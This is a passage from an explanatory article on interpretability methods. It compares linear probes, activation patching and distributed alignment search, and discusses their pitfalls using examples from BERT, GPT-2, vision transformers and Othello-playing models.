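The truth direction therefore affects the answers, but the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features are responsible. One reason is that a feature's alignment with the weights doesn't account for how active the feature is. A feature with strength f and direction d adds f(w · d) to the score of a probe with weights w. A feature with an alignment (w · d) of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 3 adds 0.6. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features using both alignment and strength, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. These results come from one layer of one model, and removing the whole direction left most answers unchanged.

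In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count objects. The model divides an image into patches and uses an extra summary token to produce its answer. Huang and Chang copied activations from one image's run into another's (activation patching) and compared the effects with the accuracy of linear probes for the count. Some activations affected the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly, while others gave accurate probes but had little effect on the answer.

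In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from patches that contained an object. Yet copying such a patch from a two-object image into the model's run on a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the one-object image already had the same object in that position. The patch apparently carried only rough information about the total, since copying one from a three-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

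Near the end of the network, probes read the count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. By then the summary token already held the count, and the model produces its answer from that token alone. The last-layer chess probes may have had the same problem, since they also read the activations after most of the computation was over.

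## How reliable are interventions for finding and testing representations?

An intervention is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that a network causally uses a representation. But an edit may leave part of its target unchanged, alter other properties, or affect the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. These risks depend on the kind of edit and on how the researcher chose its direction.

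### Adding, removing and swapping

Let d be a direction of length 1. Researchers mostly edit an activation h along it in one of these ways:

- Adding: h′ = h + αd
- Removing: h′ = h − (d · h)d
- Swapping: h′ = h + (d · hₛ − d · h)d, where hₛ is the activation from another input

Adding d tests whether moving the activations along d can change the output. The simpler Othello edits used this method. Removing d tests whether the network needs the information d carries. Swapping replaces the value along d with the value from a different input, and tests whether this is enough to change the output to match the new value.

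The results can conflict. Suppose a network stores a disc's colour twice, as x₁ and x₂, with 1 for black and −1 for white. It answers "black" when x₁ + x₂ is positive and "white" when it is negative. The table shows what happens for a black disc when a researcher edits only x₁.

| Edit | New x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | black |
| Remove x₁ | 0 | 1 | black |
| Swap in x₁ from a white disc | −1 | 0 | undecided |
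| Add −3 to x₁ | −2 | −1 | white |

Removing x₁ shows that the network can work without it, but does not show that the network ignores it. Adding −3 changes the answer, but only by giving x₁ a value that no real disc produces.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether edits do what researchers intend. They edited BERT's activations for sentences with a hidden verb, such as "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door." They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy", singular), which determines the verb's form, without changing the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys", plural).

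They checked each edit with separate probes, fitted to other sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Completeness measures how close the checking probe's output is to the ideal output. If an edit should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If an edit should remove number altogether, the ideal is 0.5 for each answer, so a probability of 0.9 for "singular" gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 if the edit leaves the probe's output for the other noun unchanged, and decreases as that output changes more. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either one is low.

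These are the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Push across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient steps on a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient steps and other searches on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
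| PGD | Gradient steps on a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A method that works well near the output may therefore be a poor choice in the middle of the network, where researchers usually edit board states.

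The two removal methods had low completeness even though AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the checking probes had never been trained on anything like the edited activations. Completeness may also understate how well removal works. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.98 for every edited activation, its output would no longer distinguish singular from plural, but completeness would be only 0.04. The low scores therefore don't prove that the information was still there.

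Before the edits, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most edit strengths. The nonlinear methods could reduce it as much, but only at strengths where they also disturbed the other noun more. A less precise edit can therefore have a large effect on the output.

### Learning a direction from swaps

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns a direction by training swaps to produce the output that a proposed algorithm predicts. For Othello, the algorithm could be "work out the board, then find the legal moves". To find a direction for D5, a researcher could start with two games in which White moves next. In the base game, Black opened on C5, so D5 is "yours". In the source game, Black opened on E3, so D5 is "mine". One training step would go like this:

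1. Run the network on the source game and save its activation at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the base game up to that layer, and replace the activation's component along d with the one from the source game.
3. Finish the run and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the base board with only D5 changed.
4. Adjust d to make those moves more probable, without changing the network's weights.

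| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Base game | C4, C6, E6 |
| Source game | D3, F3, F5 |
| Base game with D5 from the source game | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

The correct answer differs from the legal moves in either game, so ignoring the swap or copying the whole source board would give the wrong answer. F3 is legal in the source game only because E4 is black there, so if the swap makes F3 likely, it has probably carried over more than the state of D5.

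The researcher repeats these steps with many pairs of games, then tests d on new pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction. DAS can also learn a subspace with several dimensions, which is probably necessary to represent a square with three possible states.

Unlike DAS, a probe is fitted without using the network's output. If an edit along the probe's direction then produces the right moves, that is new evidence about the network. DAS selects d because swaps along it produce the right output, so the same success is less surprising and is weaker evidence of how the network normally works.

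### Swaps through inactive pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. In one example, a tiny network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

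Now take d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, the only one that normally carries x to the output. Swapping along d from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation as follows:

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1)

The swap uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output if the swap had acted on the place where the network stores its input.

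Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that introduced the names in opposite orders, aiming to make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed at layer 8. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

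| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part the MLP's output can't reflect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that couldn't affect the output by itself, as in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation and think such directions are less prone to this problem.

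Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later steps ignore, so even a faithful direction can contain a part that can't affect the output. They apply the check to the third unit of the tiny network. Swapping from 5 into 1 along that unit raises the output by 4, but by only 0.8 when that part is removed. The same calculation leaves the supposedly illusory direction with an effect of 1.6, so the real pathway does worse on the check.

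In this network, rescaling the remaining part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect of 4 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger. The check can't identify the real pathway here with either calculation, though it may be more informative in a real MLP, whose output has many dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component matters if intervening on it removes nearly half of the preference, even if this rarely flips the answer alone. Wu and colleagues object more strongly to a separate experiment on factual recall because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They point out that researchers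 should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones.

Even after the reply, the main reason to doubt the MLP direction remains. Copying the whole MLP activation transfers everything the MLP computed about the other sentence, but it didn't move the answer towards "John". So the much larger effect of one direction can't be the MLP's normal overall contribution.

### When one direction does more than the whole activation

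Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this kind of excess is common in DAS and comes largely from its training objective. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. For small changes, a swap along d changes the score by about

(w · d)(Δ · d)

Summing this over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w · Δ, the approximate effect of copying the whole activation. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the remaining directions have a negative total effect.

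For example, suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1, and so does a swap along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ. A swap along (0.92, 0.38) raises it by 1.21, and a swap along the direction perpendicular to that one lowers it by 0.21. An objective that rewards larger effects will favor (0.92, 0.38), although it describes how the inputs differ less accurately than (1, 0) does.

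Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on language tasks with fourteen models. At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. DAS trained with its usual cross-entropy objective had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, its effect was typically within 3% of that target.

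In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output as intended even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect of that kind, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small. The difference of class means, a direction chosen without using the output, usually had an effect close to that of copying the whole activation. This is a reason to prefer directions from probes when testing a representation rather than controlling the output.

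### Could a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

DAS normally looks for a linear subspace, but it could first pass the activation through a nonlinear map, swap part of the result and then undo the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map is unrestricted, the method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer gives different inputs different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it.

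In the toy game on five squares, an unrestricted map could in effect look up which transcripts went into a swap and select an activation that produces the required winner. Every swap would then succeed, whether or not the network computed the colours of the discs.

In practice, flexible maps also reached perfect or nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on Pythia language models with random weights, using sentences similar to the one about Mary and John. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

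Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists, but they point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This makes the theorem less important in practice, but their trained maps did succeed on held-out sentences, so testing on new sentences of the same kind isn't enough. A researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, and be suspicious of the original result if the map works equally well there.

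The simplest protection is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem doesn't cover them. This assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly nonlinear representations. Using only linear maps also doesn't prevent the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

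The theorem casts less doubt on the original Othello edits, even those that used a nonlinear probe. Li and colleagues trained that probe to predict board labels, not the moves the network would make after an edit, so it could not have learned to produce the right moves.

### Different directions can make the same edit

Successful steering doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction the network uses. Chawla and colleagues tested this with their model trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant that deletes trapped discs. They fitted a board probe for each game, then used both probes to edit boards in both games. Corresponding directions in the two probes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, an angle of about 48 degrees. Yet each probe edited the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probe did.

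At that angle, a push of length 1 along the wrong game's direction moves the activation 0.67 along the correct direction and 0.74 perpendicular to it. The edit can still work if the part along the correct direction is large enough. For example, if a disc changes owner after a push of 2 along the correct direction, a push of 5 along the wrong game's direction contributes about 3.4, which is more than enough. Many other directions at the same angle might work too.

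Chawla and colleagues take the result as evidence that the two games share a board representation. That is plausible, since the directions overlap far more than random ones would, but the result doesn't show that the network uses either probe's exact direction. They also tested direction leniently, editing all eight layers at once with a push whose size they hadn't fully tuned. Finding the smallest push that works for each probe would be more informative.

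### Checks for a convincing edit

The table lists a check for each of these problems, applied to an edit that should change D5 from "yours" to "mine" after Black opens on C5.

| Check | What to do | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Push along many random directions | Any push of this size changes the moves |
| Nuisance directions | Push along directions for the move number, for who placed the disc, and for a neighbouring square | The edit works through something else |
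| Matched size | Compare all directions at the same length, over a range of lengths | One direction wins only because its push is larger |
| Side effects | Read the other 63 squares with separate probes, and check that C4 and E6 stay probable | The edit changes more than D5 |
| Several layers | Edit each layer alone, then groups of layers, and report every result | The effect depends on one favourable choice |
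| New data | Choose the direction and length on some games, then test on others, including games from another source | The direction suits only the games used to find it |

The researcher should also check that the edited activation stays within the range seen in real games, at least along the probe's direction. Otherwise the network may be responding to a board signal much stronger than it normally receives.

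It is also important to compare a DAS swap with copying the whole activation at the same site. Testing on held-out examples can't replace this comparison, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the excess usually persisted on them. For a board square, the two games should differ in as little else as possible, since copying the whole activation also transfers information about the other discs.

Learned directions often easily outperform random ones, so a stronger control is a direction learned in the same way from a part of the network that shouldn't matter. Chawla and colleagues used such a control in their model of ordinary Othello and the variant that flips fewer discs. They identified a few components, including one attention head, that seemed to determine which game's rules the model followed, and steered them on new openings that were legal in both games. Before steering, moves legal only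 in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. This share rose to 68% when they steered towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when they steered towards the variant. As the control, they steered the next most important head in the same layer along its own learned direction, which barely changed the share.
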